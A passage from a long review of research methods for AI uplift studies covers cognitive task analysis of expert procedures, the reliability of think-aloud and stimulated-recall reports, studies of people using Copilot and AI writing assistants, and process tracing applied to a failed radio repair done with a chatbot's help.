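|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% of steps | 50% of steps | 43% of decisions |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

These omission rates may be too high. The lists came from later interviews with the same three surgeons, so a surgeon could be counted as omitting a step that only another surgeon considered essential. The lists also include removing polyps and choosing a tool for it, which a surgeon might have had no reason to mention if the patient had no polyps. The paper gives the number of decisions as both 14 and 16. The appendix's figure of 16 is probably correct, because 25% of 14 decisions would be 3.5.

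*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports a stronger test, on an emergency procedure for opening an airway through the neck. Three experts taught the procedure on video, and the researchers recruited three more surgeons to help produce the reference list. On average, the experts left out 71% of the knowledge on the list, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions, although the list included only five decisions.

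The researchers also interviewed the experts who had taught. Without prompting, the experts described an average of 20 of the 46 items, slightly more than the 18 or so they had mentioned while teaching. After prompting, they described 31. Asking experts to describe the procedure again therefore seems to have helped much less than asking specific questions.

The experts could put 11 more items into words once somebody asked the right questions, so those items were not tacit knowledge in the strict sense. An AI system might one day supply that information to a beginner who lacked it. The other 15 items may have been harder to put into words, or the interviewer may not have asked the right questions.

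*The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012) compared three ways of having ten trauma surgeons describe an emergency artery repair. Four surgeons described it from memory, five described it with instruments and visual aids, and one had a cognitive task analysis interview. The surgeons working from memory left out nearly 70% of the decisions. The interview produced an account about 70% more complete and accurate than the other methods. Because only one surgeon was interviewed this way, the difference may be due to that surgeon as much as to the method.

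These studies are small and closely connected. Clark and Sullivan worked on both the 2008 and 2012 studies, and the 2014 study took place at the same university as the first. The studies make it very likely that experts leave out a lot, but the exact percentages depend on the procedure and on what the researchers put on the list.

The studies measured what experts left out, but not why. The usual explanation is that practice makes a skill automatic, so experts no longer have conscious access to its parts. A surgeon might also leave something out because the learner can see it, or from a habit of not overwhelming beginners.

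### Whether the missing decisions help learners

If the omitted decisions matter, teaching them should improve performance. *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery* (Edwards, Coombs and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 12 studies with 327 participants. In the pooled randomised trials, surgical trainees taught with material from cognitive task analyses scored 1.36 standard deviations higher on knowledge (interval 0.67 to 2.05) and 2.06 higher on technical performance (interval 1.17 to 2.96) than trainees taught conventionally.

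If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 2.06 would put the average trainee in the first group ahead of about 98% of the other group. An effect that large is hard to believe. The studies averaged only 27 participants each, and Edwards and colleagues had some concerns about bias, partly because the studies' researchers might have chosen which results to report.

Some comparisons also gave one group more teaching. *Cognitive Training in Orthopaedic Surgery* describes a trial from the same review in which 16 trainees either used a tool based on cognitive task analysis or received no additional material. A good ordinary textbook might have produced part of the benefit. The effect is credible in direction but probably not in size.

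The results for medical students are more relevant to uplift studies because those studies often recruit beginners. In the two studies that tested technical performance and included only students, the training made no significant difference. Edwards and colleagues suggest that people may need basic surgical skills before they can use advice about difficult decisions.

But students can learn the information. In another trial described in *Cognitive Training in Orthopaedic Surgery*, 100 medical students studied a hand operation with either an app based on cognitive task analysis or a video lecture. The app group averaged 89.3% on a multiple-choice test, and the lecture group averaged 75.6%. Beginners may therefore learn what an expert would decide without being able to carry it out. This explanation is tentative because the studies used different procedures and teaching materials, but it would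 fit the larger effects of AI on written plans than on laboratory work.

### Whether two analysts find the same decisions

Militello and colleagues tested their method with 23 graduate students who had no experience with such analyses. The students interviewed either fire commanders or naval electronic warfare technicians, who use signals from other ships and aircraft to assess threats. About half learned the method's three interviews in a six-hour workshop, and the rest devised their own questions. Each student led one interview and observed another.

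In the tables made by students who had learned the method, about 93% of the items concerned thinking rather than plain facts or actions, and experts judged that 90% to 95% of the content was information that only experienced people were likely to know. But their results differed little from those of students who had devised their own questions. The groups were small, and all the students had learned to fill in the final table, which may have guided everyone's questions. The evaluation shows that beginners can collect useful information after a day's training, but gives little evidence that the three interviews were the reason.

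It was even harder to tell whether different students had found the same decisions. Every firefighting table by a student using the method covered assessing the situation and planning a response, but this is very general agreement. The researchers tried to match individual items, which meant deciding, for example, whether "look of the smoke" meant the same as "color and movement of smoke", and they abandoned the attempt. Their informal impression was that most students had not identified the same decisions, perhaps because each had heard only two experts rather than the three to five that Militello and colleagues normally recommend.

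Experts also disagreed about what mattered. Two firefighting instructors gave the same importance rating to 76% of the students' proposed changes to a training manual. Two electronic warfare instructors agreed on only 34%, apparently because they had served on different kinds of ship and taught different courses. If an analysis draws all its experts from one laboratory or company, its importance ratings could also depend on their particular backgrounds.

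The critical decision method also leaves analysts a lot of freedom. Wong (2003), in *Critical Decision Method data analysis*, points out that the method's two main published descriptions include little detail on how to analyse the interviews. Two analysts could therefore follow the same interview procedure and still draw different conclusions from the transcripts.

Step-level results can depend on how analysts divide a step into decisions. If one analyst treats choosing a part and checking it as a single decision while another separates them, the same trial could appear to show AI helping at one point or two. Researchers can reduce this problem by fixing the list of decisions before they see any results, though the list may still be wrong.

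### What the method can add to an uplift study

A cognitive task analysis can give researchers reasons for including each step. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, from two societies of surgeons, recommends interviewing experts about each step of an operation. The experts describe good and bad performance, errors they have seen and the skills the step requires. They also identify the step that matters most to the patient's outcome.

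Cognitive task analysis also separates actions from decisions. In the Active Site trial's cloning task, people with AI were ahead at requesting materials, which is an action, but not at choosing the right ones, which is a decision.

Cognitive task analysis can also help distinguish missing information from missing skill. The forecaster's rule about the tenth floor is information, and a newcomer could use it the day they heard it. Feeling for ridges in a tyre is partly a skill. A chatbot can advise someone to run a hand along the sidewall, but the person may need to handle several tyres before they can tell a ridge from dirt.

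This distinction affects what we can infer about future models from a weak result. If novices fail because nobody has told them the rule, a model that supplies it could quickly raise their success rate, but better answers may help much less if they fail because they need practice. Many steps require both knowledge of the rule and practice, and an expert's account cannot show how much of each a particular novice lacks.

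*How well do software assistants for minimally invasive partial nephrectomy meet surgeon information needs?* comes close to this use. The researchers adapted the knowledge audit for keyhole operations that remove part of a kidney. For each step, they asked participants about the challenges they faced, the cues and strategies they used and the information they wished they had. The answers indicate where software might help surgeons, but measuring whether it does would require comparing operations with and without it.

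Researchers could also interview the people in a trial. In *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation*, by Militello, Salwei and colleagues, 102 anaesthesiologists worked through simulated emergencies and described their decisions after each one. The Active Site trial was close to that size, so interviews are feasible in a trial that large. One of the main difficulties was keeping the interviews consistent across a large team at several sites.

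#### Experts are not novices

Most analyses describe how an expert performs a task, but many uplift trials recruit people who have never done it. A novice may fail at something too basic for experts to mention, or succeed by a clumsy method they would not use. Applied cognitive task analysis covers novices' errors but relies on experts to guess them. Those guesses can be poor, as the virologists' forecasts and the planners' assumptions were in the Active Site trial.

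Militello and colleagues suggest giving the same simulation to people with different levels of experience. An analyst would then have to guess less, because they could see which cues the novices missed. The analyst could also see where novices and experts understand the situation differently, even when they choose the same action.

An expert's account may also leave out decisions that arise only when someone uses AI. A skilled radio builder who never consults a chatbot doesn't have to decide whether to believe it. For a beginner, this may be the hardest decision in the procedure, as it seems to have been for members of the public choosing among a chatbot's medical suggestions. Hoffman's questions about trusting and modifying guidance would be more useful here than another list of the expert's cues.

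#### Time and secrecy

Cognitive task analysis is slow. Sullivan and colleagues estimate that their colonoscopy analysis took about 30 hours, and they cite a rule of thumb that each hour of focused expertise takes 30 to 35 hours to capture. The surgeons' framework typically calls for more than 15 experts and allows three to six months. That is long compared with the intervals between new AI models, but researchers could use the same list of decisions to test several generations of models, as long as people still make those decisions themselves.

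A thorough analysis of a dangerous procedure would itself create a risk, because it would record the cues and judgements that ordinary instructions leave out. Surgeons use such analyses for teaching for the same reason. Researchers studying misuse therefore have a reason to analyse harmless substitute tasks, although the difficult decisions in a substitute may differ from those in the dangerous procedure.

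## Verbal reports and how far they can be trusted

An expert can explain how to choose a radio part, but only the beginner might be able to say what they were thinking when a chatbot recommended the wrong one. Researchers collect these reports by asking people to describe their thoughts during a task or soon after it. Psychologists have argued for decades about how far to believe the reports, partly because people can give a sensible reason for something they did without remembering why they did it.

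### How a think-aloud study works

In a think-aloud study, a researcher gives someone a task and asks them to say whatever comes to mind as they work. If the person goes quiet, the researcher reminds them to keep talking but avoids asking questions. Someone building a radio with a chatbot's help might say that the diagram shows a striped part, that the chatbot called it something else, and that the chatbot is probably right.

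The researcher transcribes the recording, divides it into short statements and codes each one, for example as reading the diagram, considering a part or doubting the chatbot. The codes show the order in which the builder considered the options, including any the builder rejected without touching a part or typing a message, which a chat log would not record.

Coding verbal reports takes so much training and time that traditional studies often had only a few participants. *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025) uses language models to do the coding and compares their maps of people's reasoning with those made by human coders. Automated coding could make the method practical for trials with hundreds of people, but it does not make the reports themselves more accurate.

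### What people should be able to report

*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) proposed the most influential theory of when these reports are reliable. The theory assumes that people can report only what they are attending to, which is held in a short-term memory of perhaps four items, or what they have stored in long-term memory and can retrieve. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head might mention 315, the product of 7 and 45, on the way to 765, but someone adding 3 and 4 has no intermediate step to mention because the answer comes straight from memory.

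The theory distinguishes three levels of report by how much extra thinking they require.

| Level | What the person does | Radio builder's report | Predicted effect on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Says words that are already in mind | Repeats a part number while looking for the part | None |
| 2 | Puts a picture or other wordless thought into words | Describes where a wire seems to lead | Slower, but otherwise unchanged |
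| 3 | Selects, explains or works something out in order to report it | Gives a reason for each connection | May change how the person thinks |

The level of a verbal report depends on what the participant does, not on what the researchers call their method. A participant asked to think aloud may start explaining things to the listener, which moves the report from Level 1 or 2 to Level 3.

Ericsson and Simon treat a person's statement as behaviour to be explained, like a pause or a move in a game, rather than taking it as true. Many things could lead a builder to say "I used a plan". If the builder describes a specific plan that also matches the order in which they fitted the parts, the description is harder to explain unless they had the plan in mind.

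### During the task or afterwards

Concurrent reports record thoughts before people forget them, but talking competes with the task for attention. Retrospective reports let people work in silence but rely on memory. Ericsson and Simon estimate that storing a new item in long-term memory takes eight to ten seconds of attention, so people may forget a passing doubt about a chatbot's answer by the end of the session.

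They recommend asking people about a single attempt at a short task, immediately after they finish it. A general question such as "How did you do these tasks?" can lead people to fill gaps in their memory with ideas about how the tasks should be done. The critical decision method partly avoids this problem by asking the expert about only one incident, although that incident may be years old.

The wording of the question also matters. If an interviewer asks the radio builder, "Did the chatbot make you change the part?", a "yes" is weak evidence because the question suggests the answer. "Did anything make you change the part?" is better. The best evidence would be the builder mentioning the chatbot's advice when asked only to recall what happened.

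Many researchers now help people remember a session by replaying a recording of it, a method called *stimulated recall*. In *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts* (2025), participants searched with an AI tool in silence for 25 minutes. The researchers then played back the screen recording, pausing where the participant had sent a query or clicked on a source, and asked about those moments for 10 to 20 minutes. They chose this method to avoid the mental load of talking while searching.

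### Whether reporting changes performance

Ericsson and Simon reviewed experiments that compared people who thought aloud with people who worked silently. In one from 1973, participants saw pairs of letters and had to discover which feature, such as size or colour, marked the correct letter. The 40 people who thought aloud solved about as many problems as the 20 who worked silently, but took about 50% longer. In another, seven people who thought aloud and 64 who worked silently searched for logic proofs in much the same way and explored similar dead ends.

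In 2011, Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best published a much larger test, a meta-analysis of 94 comparisons involving almost 3,500 people. The average correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. But people who had to describe or explain their thoughts performed better than people who worked silently. All the procedures tended to make people slower.

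Ericsson helped write both the theory and the meta-analysis, but the theory had predicted this pattern three decades earlier. An average effect near zero could still conceal help on some tasks and harm on others. The slowing also matters in an uplift trial with a time limit. If thinking aloud makes a task take 50% longer, some people who would have finished in eight hours will run out of time.

Experiments with the Tower of Hanoi show why explanations have a different effect. The puzzle is to move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Gagné and Smith found in 1962 that people who had to give a reason for every move solved the practice puzzles in fewer moves and then did better on a harder puzzle. In a follow-up by Wilder and Harvey, people who thought of their reasons without saying them needed just as few moves. The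 benefit therefore seems to come from having to think of a reason rather than from saying it.

#### Describing a face

Describing something in words can also make it harder to recognize later. In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Some then wrote a description of the robber, while others listed US states and their capitals. Those who described him were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up. The researchers called this *verbal overshadowing*.

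Later studies found smaller effects, and there were signs that journals had favoured positive results. Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, therefore repeated the experiment in 31 laboratories, which all registered their plans in advance. Participants watched the 44-second video, spent five minutes describing the robber or listing countries and capitals, did a crossword for 20 minutes and then saw the line-up. Describing the robber lowered correct identifications by only 4 percentage points.

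However, the organisers had mistakenly put the unrelated task after the description, when the original experiment had put it before. Before anyone had analysed the results, they decided to run a second experiment in the original order, and 22 of the laboratories completed it. This time the effect was 16 points. Verbal overshadowing is therefore real, but it is probably smaller than first reported and depends heavily on timing.

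Ericsson (2002) had already discussed verbal overshadowing in terms of the theory, whose recommended procedures let people express their thoughts freely. Few people would spend five minutes describing every feature of a face unless asked, so doing it is not free expression, and the result doesn't contradict the claim about Levels 1 and 2. It is still a warning for studies of tasks that depend on recognising something by eye. A beginner who has to describe a good solder joint might become worse at spotting one, particularly if tested straight afterwards.

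### Whether the reports are accurate

A verbal report can be wrong even if giving it doesn't change performance. The best-known evidence comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. No shopper gave position as a reason, and almost all denied that it could have affected their choice when the researchers asked about it.

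Nisbett and Wilson also found that participants in an experiment were often no better at naming what had influenced them than outsiders who had only read about it. They concluded that people answer such questions using general theories about what usually causes what, rather than introspection.

#### Ericsson and Simon's answer

Ericsson and Simon accepted most of the findings but thought the researchers had asked the wrong questions. They made three objections. Participants could answer many of the questions without consulting their memories, which is why outsiders gave the same answers. The researchers often asked about thoughts long after they had occurred. The researchers also sometimes asked for information that had never been in participants' minds, such as why their group behaved differently from another group they had never met.

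The last objection applies well to the stocking example. The effect of position is visible only across the choices of many shoppers. A shopper who thought "this one feels smoother" may have reported that thought correctly, even if the stocking felt smoother only because they handled it last.

Ericsson and Simon also reinterpreted a 1931 experiment in which people solved a puzzle after receiving a hint. Nisbett and Wilson had cited it because many people did not mention the hint afterwards. Ericsson and Simon pointed out that those people described the solution as arriving in a single step, whereas everyone who described several steps did mention the hint. The hint may have passed too quickly through the attention of those who didn't mention it to leave a memory.

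The two sides agreed on more than their titles suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to, what they plan to do and what intermediate results they have reached. Ericsson and Simon think a verbal protocol can capture roughly the same things. But Ericsson and Simon admitted that they could only speculate about what Nisbett and Wilson's participants would have reported under better conditions, because nobody had run the studies under those conditions.

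When researchers do ask about current thoughts, the reports can match behaviour closely. In one experiment, people sorted illustrated cards into two piles while stating the rule they were following. They put 71.8% of the cards in the correct pile but stated a correct rule only 48.4% of the time, which the experimenters took as proof that the rules did not guide the sorting. Dulany and O'Connell repeated the work in 1963 and found a simpler explanation. With two piles, someone who doesn't know the rule is right half the time. If a share *k* of the answers came from knowledge and the rest from guessing, then

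*k* + 0.5 × (1 − *k*) = 0.718

which gives *k* = 0.436, close to the share of correct rules. In their own data, people put the card where their stated rule said it should go on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

This debate affects how researchers should treat answers to the question they most want to ask in uplift studies, whether the AI helped. A participant who made the attempt with AI has no memory of making it without AI, so their answer is an opinion, however honest. METR's developers were answering this kind of question when they said that AI had sped them up, though it had slowed them down. They might have been much more reliable if asked what they were trying to do when they wrote a particular prompt.

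#### Explaining a choice one did not make

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues checked the reasons people gave for a choice against what they had actually chosen. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked the person to explain their choice. People detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps. In the other cases they explained a choice they had not made, and some praised features, such as earrings, that the woman they had chosen did not have. The researchers called this *choice blindness*.

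Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the procedure in 2013, but for some choices a trained interviewer first helped the person describe in detail how they had made the choice. With this help, people detected the swap 80% of the time. The researchers conclude that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can become aware with skilled guidance.

The result shows that a careful interview can make people much more likely to notice the swap. It is weaker evidence that the reasons they gave were true. Someone who has just spent several minutes describing a choice will remember the chosen face better, and so can notice the swap even without knowing why they chose that face.

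Choice blindness is also a reason to be cautious about stimulated recall. A replay helps people remember, but it also prompts them to explain what they see. A radio builder who sees on the recording that they followed the chatbot's advice can give a good reason for doing so, whether or not they had that reason at the time.

### What people leave out

Accurate reports can still be incomplete. In an experiment from the 1970s, people learned to sort items by a rule and wrote the rule down in about eight words on average. A week later they sorted the items again using only their written descriptions, and strangers sorted them using the same descriptions. People's second attempts matched the strangers' sorting more closely than they matched their own first attempts. They must have known something when they first sorted the items that they had not written down, though the differences were small.

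Ericsson and Simon's theory predicts two large gaps in what people can report, one of which is in practised skills. With enough repetition, people stop attending to the intermediate steps, so they cannot report them. In a 1966 experiment, people memorised pairs of items, often with the help of a linking word they had learned earlier. Those who went through the list ten more times after learning it were less likely to report using a link. A beginner may therefore be able to report a step that an expert cannot, which would help explain why surgeons left so many decisions out of their teaching.

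Verbal reports also leave gaps when the work is manual. In a study from 1910, people could solve a mechanical puzzle several times and still give only a rough account of how they did it. In another study, people working on puzzles by hand said things like "Yep" and "Dammit" but did not describe the movements they were judging. A radio builder who is thinking aloud may say "now the joint," fall silent while overheating ruins the board, and then say "oh no."

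Experimenters can get people to say more by having them tell someone else which puzzle piece to move instead of moving it themselves. But this changes the task. For example, a builder who directs an assistant's soldering iron has to plan each movement in words and no longer needs a steady hand.

People also tend to fall silent when a task becomes very demanding, so silence in a transcript may mean that a step was too easy to need thought or so hard that it left no attention for talking. The psychologist Karl Duncker observed that a protocol is relatively reliable "only for what it positively contains". A participant who says they doubted the chatbot probably did, but researchers can't conclude that someone trusted it because they didn't mention doubt.

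Verbal reports are limited in what they can contribute to laboratory uplift studies, where much of the difficulty may lie in handling equipment. They should be more informative about how participants choose a method, interpret a result or decide whether to believe an AI system's answer.

### What analysts find in the same recording

Even a complete and accurate recording needs someone to interpret it. Companies often use think-aloud sessions to find out where a website or program confuses people, and Morten Hertzum and Niels Ebbe Jacobsen examined whether different evaluators of these sessions find the same problems. In one study, four evaluators watched recordings of the same four users and together listed 93 problems. Only 20% of the problems were on all four evaluators' lists, and 46% were on just one.

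Hertzum and Jacobsen (2001) called this the *evaluator effect* and reviewed 11 studies of it, covering think-aloud tests and two kinds of expert inspection. They measured agreement between two evaluators as

agreement = problems both found / problems either found

If two people each list ten problems and five appear on both lists, they have found 15 problems in total, so their agreement is 5/15, or 33%. Average agreement in the studies ranged from 5% to 65%.

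Evaluators may each notice a different part of a long list of real problems, so low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that they invented any. Hertzum and Jacobsen attributed low agreement to vague goals, vague procedures and vague standards for what counts as a problem, and recommended using more than one evaluator for important work.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a fixed set of items, so it can miss disagreement about which items to choose. Two coders may agree well on whether each of 100 statements expresses doubt about the chatbot, but still disagree about which moments explain why the radio failed. An uplift study that used think-aloud to find where AI misled people would face this second, harder kind of disagreement, because analysts would have to decide for themselves what counts as being misled.

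### Developers thinking aloud with Copilot

Researchers have begun to use these methods to study people working with language models. *No Two Developers Think Alike* (Richards, Alves de Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions held between March and May 2025 with 18 professionals, most of them software developers, and nine students. Participants used the chat function of GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, and had up to 40 minutes to add, change or fix features in a small web application while narrating their thoughts over a video call. A researcher reminded them to keep talking and interviewed them for about 25 minutes afterwards.

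Richards and colleagues labelled every prompt by features such as its purpose and what the participant did with the answer. They then used a statistical method to find prompts that tended to occur together, which gave five patterns of use.

| Pattern | What the developer asks Copilot to do |
|---|---|
| Navigator | Find the right place in the code |
| Autopilot | Solve the whole problem at once |
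| Deputy | Work towards a solution together, step by step |
| Technician | Write a small piece of code to the developer's specification |
| Scholar | Explain code or supply information |

They then used the transcripts to find out why people worked in these ways, and identified ten needs, including saving effort, learning, staying in control and being able to trust the result. A prompt containing the full text of the task looks the same in a log whether the developer can't solve the problem, wants to save time or is curious about what Copilot can do. The transcripts can show which motive applied. This matters for uplift because a developer who can't solve the problem may fail without AI, while one who wants to save time would just finish later.

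More experienced programmers tended to use Copilot more as a technician and less as a navigator, autopilot or deputy. People who used it more as an autopilot reported less mental demand, and those who used it more as a scholar reported more effort. Richards and colleagues tested many such correlations among only 27 people without correcting for the number of tests, so some are probably due to chance.

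Because the study had no group without AI and no group that worked silently, it can't show whether Copilot improved anyone's work or whether narrating changed how participants used it. One researcher coded most of the transcripts, after two people had independently coded the first two and agreed on a scheme. No new broad categories appeared after the seventeenth participant, which suggests that more interviews would have added little to this scheme, but a different analyst might have started with a different scheme.

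### Writers who felt in control

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) used stimulated recall to study people writing with an AI assistant. Nineteen people from the US and UK wrote a short opinion piece on whether social media is good for society. Whenever they paused for about two seconds, an assistant based on GPT-3, now a very old model, suggested how to continue. The researchers had secretly instructed it to favour one side. Immediately afterwards, an interviewer replayed the session, stopping where a suggestion had appeared or been accepted to ask what the writer had been thinking.

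Many writers said the suggestions interrupted them. They stopped working out what they thought and started deciding whether they agreed with the assistant. Two said that after a few sentences they began accepting suggestions without reading them to the end. A log would record those acceptances the same way as careful ones.

The writers still felt in control because they could reject or edit any suggestion. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions critical of it because they "weren't wrong".

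To see whether suggestions had more influence than writers believed, Bhat and colleagues analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from an earlier experiment with different people. Writers with the critical assistant wrote more about harms such as addiction and bullying, while those with the positive one wrote more about benefits such as staying connected. The experimenters had assigned each person's assistant, so this is good evidence that the suggestions changed what people wrote about.

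Another result is less convincing. The odds that a writer covered a topic were about four times as high if the assistant had suggested something on it, and 1.65 times as high when the researchers counted only the words people had typed themselves. But the assistant based its suggestions on what people had already written. Someone who began a sentence about loneliness would get suggestions about loneliness, so part of the association may come from the writer's influence on the suggestions.

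The logs also partly support the writers' accounts of being interrupted. People with AI took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7% sooner. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds. If the assistant had been running for people without AI, it would have shown suggestions for about 72 seconds during their natural pauses. The difference is consistent with people spending time evaluating suggestions, although the logs don't record what they were thinking.

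Several writers acknowledged in the interview that their text had moved away from what they first intended, so Bhat and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they write that the writers did not notice the assistant's influence. It is hard to say whether the writers noticed this while writing or only when they watched the replay. The interviewer's questions may also have influenced what they said. "What did this suggestion make you think?" presupposes that the suggestion affected the writer's thinking, and "What were you planning to write here?" presupposes a plan.

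The study used interviews to describe how the writers dealt with suggestions, and compared assistants to test whether the suggestions made a difference. Using different evidence for each question was its strength, because the writers' feeling of control would have been poor evidence of the suggestions' effect.

### Think-aloud in an uplift trial

No public uplift trial appears to have used a formal think-aloud protocol. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and describes their designs using terms such as classroom exercises, randomised red-team exercises and controlled laboratory trials. The trials with the most detailed records relied on logs, notes, surveys and written reflections.

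Romero-Severson and colleagues advise observers in future laboratory trials not to infer what participants are thinking or feeling. They recommend recording how people interact with the AI system, including their prompts, so that the results depend less on an observer's judgement. The advice is sensible because observers can easily mistake concentration for confusion. Researchers could still ask participants what they are thinking or feeling, but the answers would raise some problems that older think-aloud research did not face.

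#### Prompts are already a kind of report

A chatbot user's prompts put part of their thinking into words, but they are closer to a Level 3 report than to spontaneous thinking aloud. People write prompts to obtain something, and they leave out whatever they think the chatbot doesn't need. Ericsson and Simon note that explaining something to another person takes more processing than making a note for oneself. They also cite a study which found that people evaluated and censored their ideas more when writing them down than when saying them aloud.

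Asking participants to explain their decisions could distort a comparison between people with and without AI. Suppose that 30% of people building a radio succeed without AI and 50% succeed with it, an uplift of 20 percentage points. The researchers then ask everyone to explain each decision. People without AI benefit from having to think of reasons, and 40% of them succeed. People with AI had already been explaining their problems to the chatbot, so their success rate stays at 50%. The measured uplift falls to 10 percentage points, although the chatbot is as useful as before.

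Describing a problem aloud could also distort the results in the opposite direction, by helping people write better prompts. None of the studies above measured either effect. To detect them, some people in each arm would have to work silently, which would make an already expensive trial larger.

#### Asking why may make people more careful

Researchers who study AI users often want to know why someone accepted an answer. In *How Students Use Generative AI for Software Testing* (2025), for example, students using ChatGPT had to say what they were doing and why. Asking why counts as asking for an explanation under Ericsson and Simon's definition. If giving reasons improves people's moves in a puzzle, it may also lead them to check a chatbot's answer they would otherwise have copied.

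The designers of some AI tools hope for this effect. The study of AI search described earlier sent some participants cues during their session to encourage critical thinking. A researcher who keeps asking "Why do you believe that?" may do much the same thing unintentionally. The trial would then underestimate how often people follow bad advice when nobody is watching. It might also overestimate how much AI helps them, if the extra checking catches errors that would normally ruin the work.

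Plain think-aloud instructions should carry less of this risk. Asking for reasons only at the end of a step should also reduce it, though participants who expect to be asked at the next step may start preparing their answers.

#### Everyone knows who has the AI

Participants who know whether they have been given an AI system can't give a neutral account of it. Those with a chatbot may credit it for a success they would have had anyway, and those without one may blame a failure on not having it. Answers to general questions are especially prone to this bias.

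Coders, too, usually know which study arm a builder was in, because a transcript that mentions a chatbot reveals it. Removing the model's name would not help much, since the transcript would still include the builder's account of asking a question and doubting the reply.

Participants in the comparison arm may also fail to report that they used AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI safety evaluations, notes that search engines increasingly include AI and that participants may use commercial AI tools after hours or share information with one another. People who break the rules have a reason not to mention it, particularly if they could lose a bonus. Others may read an AI-written summary at the top of their search results and honestly report only that they looked something up online. A screen recording could capture the summary, but only if the participant was using the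 trial's computer.

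## Combining trials with explanations of individual cases

Suppose someone tries to repair an old radio with a chatbot's help, and the radio still makes no sound. The chat log contains a wrong instruction, a solder joint looks untidy, and the repairer blames the chatbot. A trial could estimate how often people succeed at such repairs with and without a chatbot, but it could not explain why this one failed. Political scientists face a similar problem because they cannot rerun wars or elections. They use within-case process tracing to choose between explanations of a single event.

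The method relies on diagnostic evidence, Collier's term in *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011) for evidence that helps a researcher tell one explanation from another. Recognising it takes prior knowledge, such as how often untidy joints still conduct. Collier also insists on careful description, because explaining a sequence of events requires knowing how things stood at each important moment. For the radio, that means establishing what the chatbot said, what the repairer did next and what state the board is in.

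Beach and Pedersen, in *Process Tracing Methods*, distinguish between testing a theory of how a cause works, building such a theory from the evidence, and explaining one particular outcome. Explaining why the radio was silent is a task of the third kind. This one case cannot show whether chatbots often mislead people in the same way.

### Four tests for one failed repair

The repairer had replaced a capacitor that works only one way round. A stripe marks its negative side, but the chatbot said to connect the striped side to the positive terminal, and the capacitor is now in backwards. Blaming the chatbot's instruction for the failure means claiming both that it led the repairer to fit the capacitor backwards and that the backwards capacitor kept the radio silent. The rival explanations are a solder joint that does not conduct and a speaker that was already broken.

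Collier describes four tests for judging an explanation against evidence. The tests adapt a scheme by Andrew Bennett, who built on categories Stephen Van Evera published in 1997. They differ in whether an explanation must pass to remain plausible and whether passing is enough to confirm it.

| Test | Evidence in the radio case | If researchers find it | If they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The repairer followed the chatbot's advice on most other steps | The explanation is slightly more likely | It is slightly less likely |
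| Hoop | The chatbot gave the wrong instruction before the repairer fitted the capacitor | The explanation survives but is unconfirmed | It fails |
| Smoking gun | Video shows the repairer holding the capacitor correctly, reading the answer and turning it round | The instruction almost certainly caused the mistake | The explanation is somewhat weaker |
| Doubly decisive | The radio plays once a technician changes only the direction of the capacitor | The backwards capacitor kept it silent, and the rivals fail | The explanation fails |

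The video would be strong evidence about the mistake but not about the cause of the silence, since the speaker could already have been broken. The technician's repair has the opposite limitation. It also isn't doubly decisive, because turning the capacitor round means resoldering it, which might fix a bad joint at the same time. And if the radio stayed silent after the repair, the reversed capacitor could still be to blame, because it might already have damaged something else. BetterEvaluation, an online library of evaluation methods, notes that doubly decisive evidence is rarely available in practice.

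Each rival explanation needs its own evidence. A meter reading that showed no connection across the joint would support the bad-joint explanation, especially if repairing that joint alone brought back the sound. A reading that showed a good connection would count against it, even if the joint looked untidy. Researchers could rule out a faulty speaker if the speaker worked when connected to another radio.

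More than one explanation may be true. In a 2019 addendum, Collier recommends later work by Sherry Zaks on rival explanations that do not exclude each other. For example, the capacitor could be backwards and the joint bad, and either fault alone would silence the radio. The chatbot would still have made an error, but correcting it would not have saved the repair. This difference matters to someone deciding what to improve in the chatbot.

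### How much each piece of evidence should count

Collier warns against applying the four categories rigidly, and the addendum recommends newer methods that replace them with probabilities. These methods use Bayes' rule, which can be written in terms of odds:

odds after seeing the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the explanation is true ÷ chance of it if the explanation is false)

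Suppose researchers start by giving the wrong instruction a 50% chance of being the cause, or odds of 1 to 1. They think a video would show the repairer turning the capacitor round in 30% of cases where the instruction was the cause and 2% of cases where it was not. Because the first figure is 15 times the second, seeing this on the video raises the odds to 15 to 1, a probability of 94%. Not seeing it lowers the probability only to 42%.

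In a hoop test, by contrast, missing evidence changes the probability more than finding it does. The researchers might expect a 98% chance of finding the wrong instruction logged before the capacitor went in if it was the cause, and a 30% chance if it was not. Finding it would raise the probability that it was the cause from 50% to 77%, while not finding it would lower that probability to 3%. The probability would not fall to zero because the log could be incomplete.

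These percentages are judgements, and other researchers might choose differently. If someone thought the scene on the video would occur in 10% of cases where the instruction was not the cause, the ratio would fall to 3 and the probability to 75%. Writing the numbers down at least lets researchers see where they disagree.

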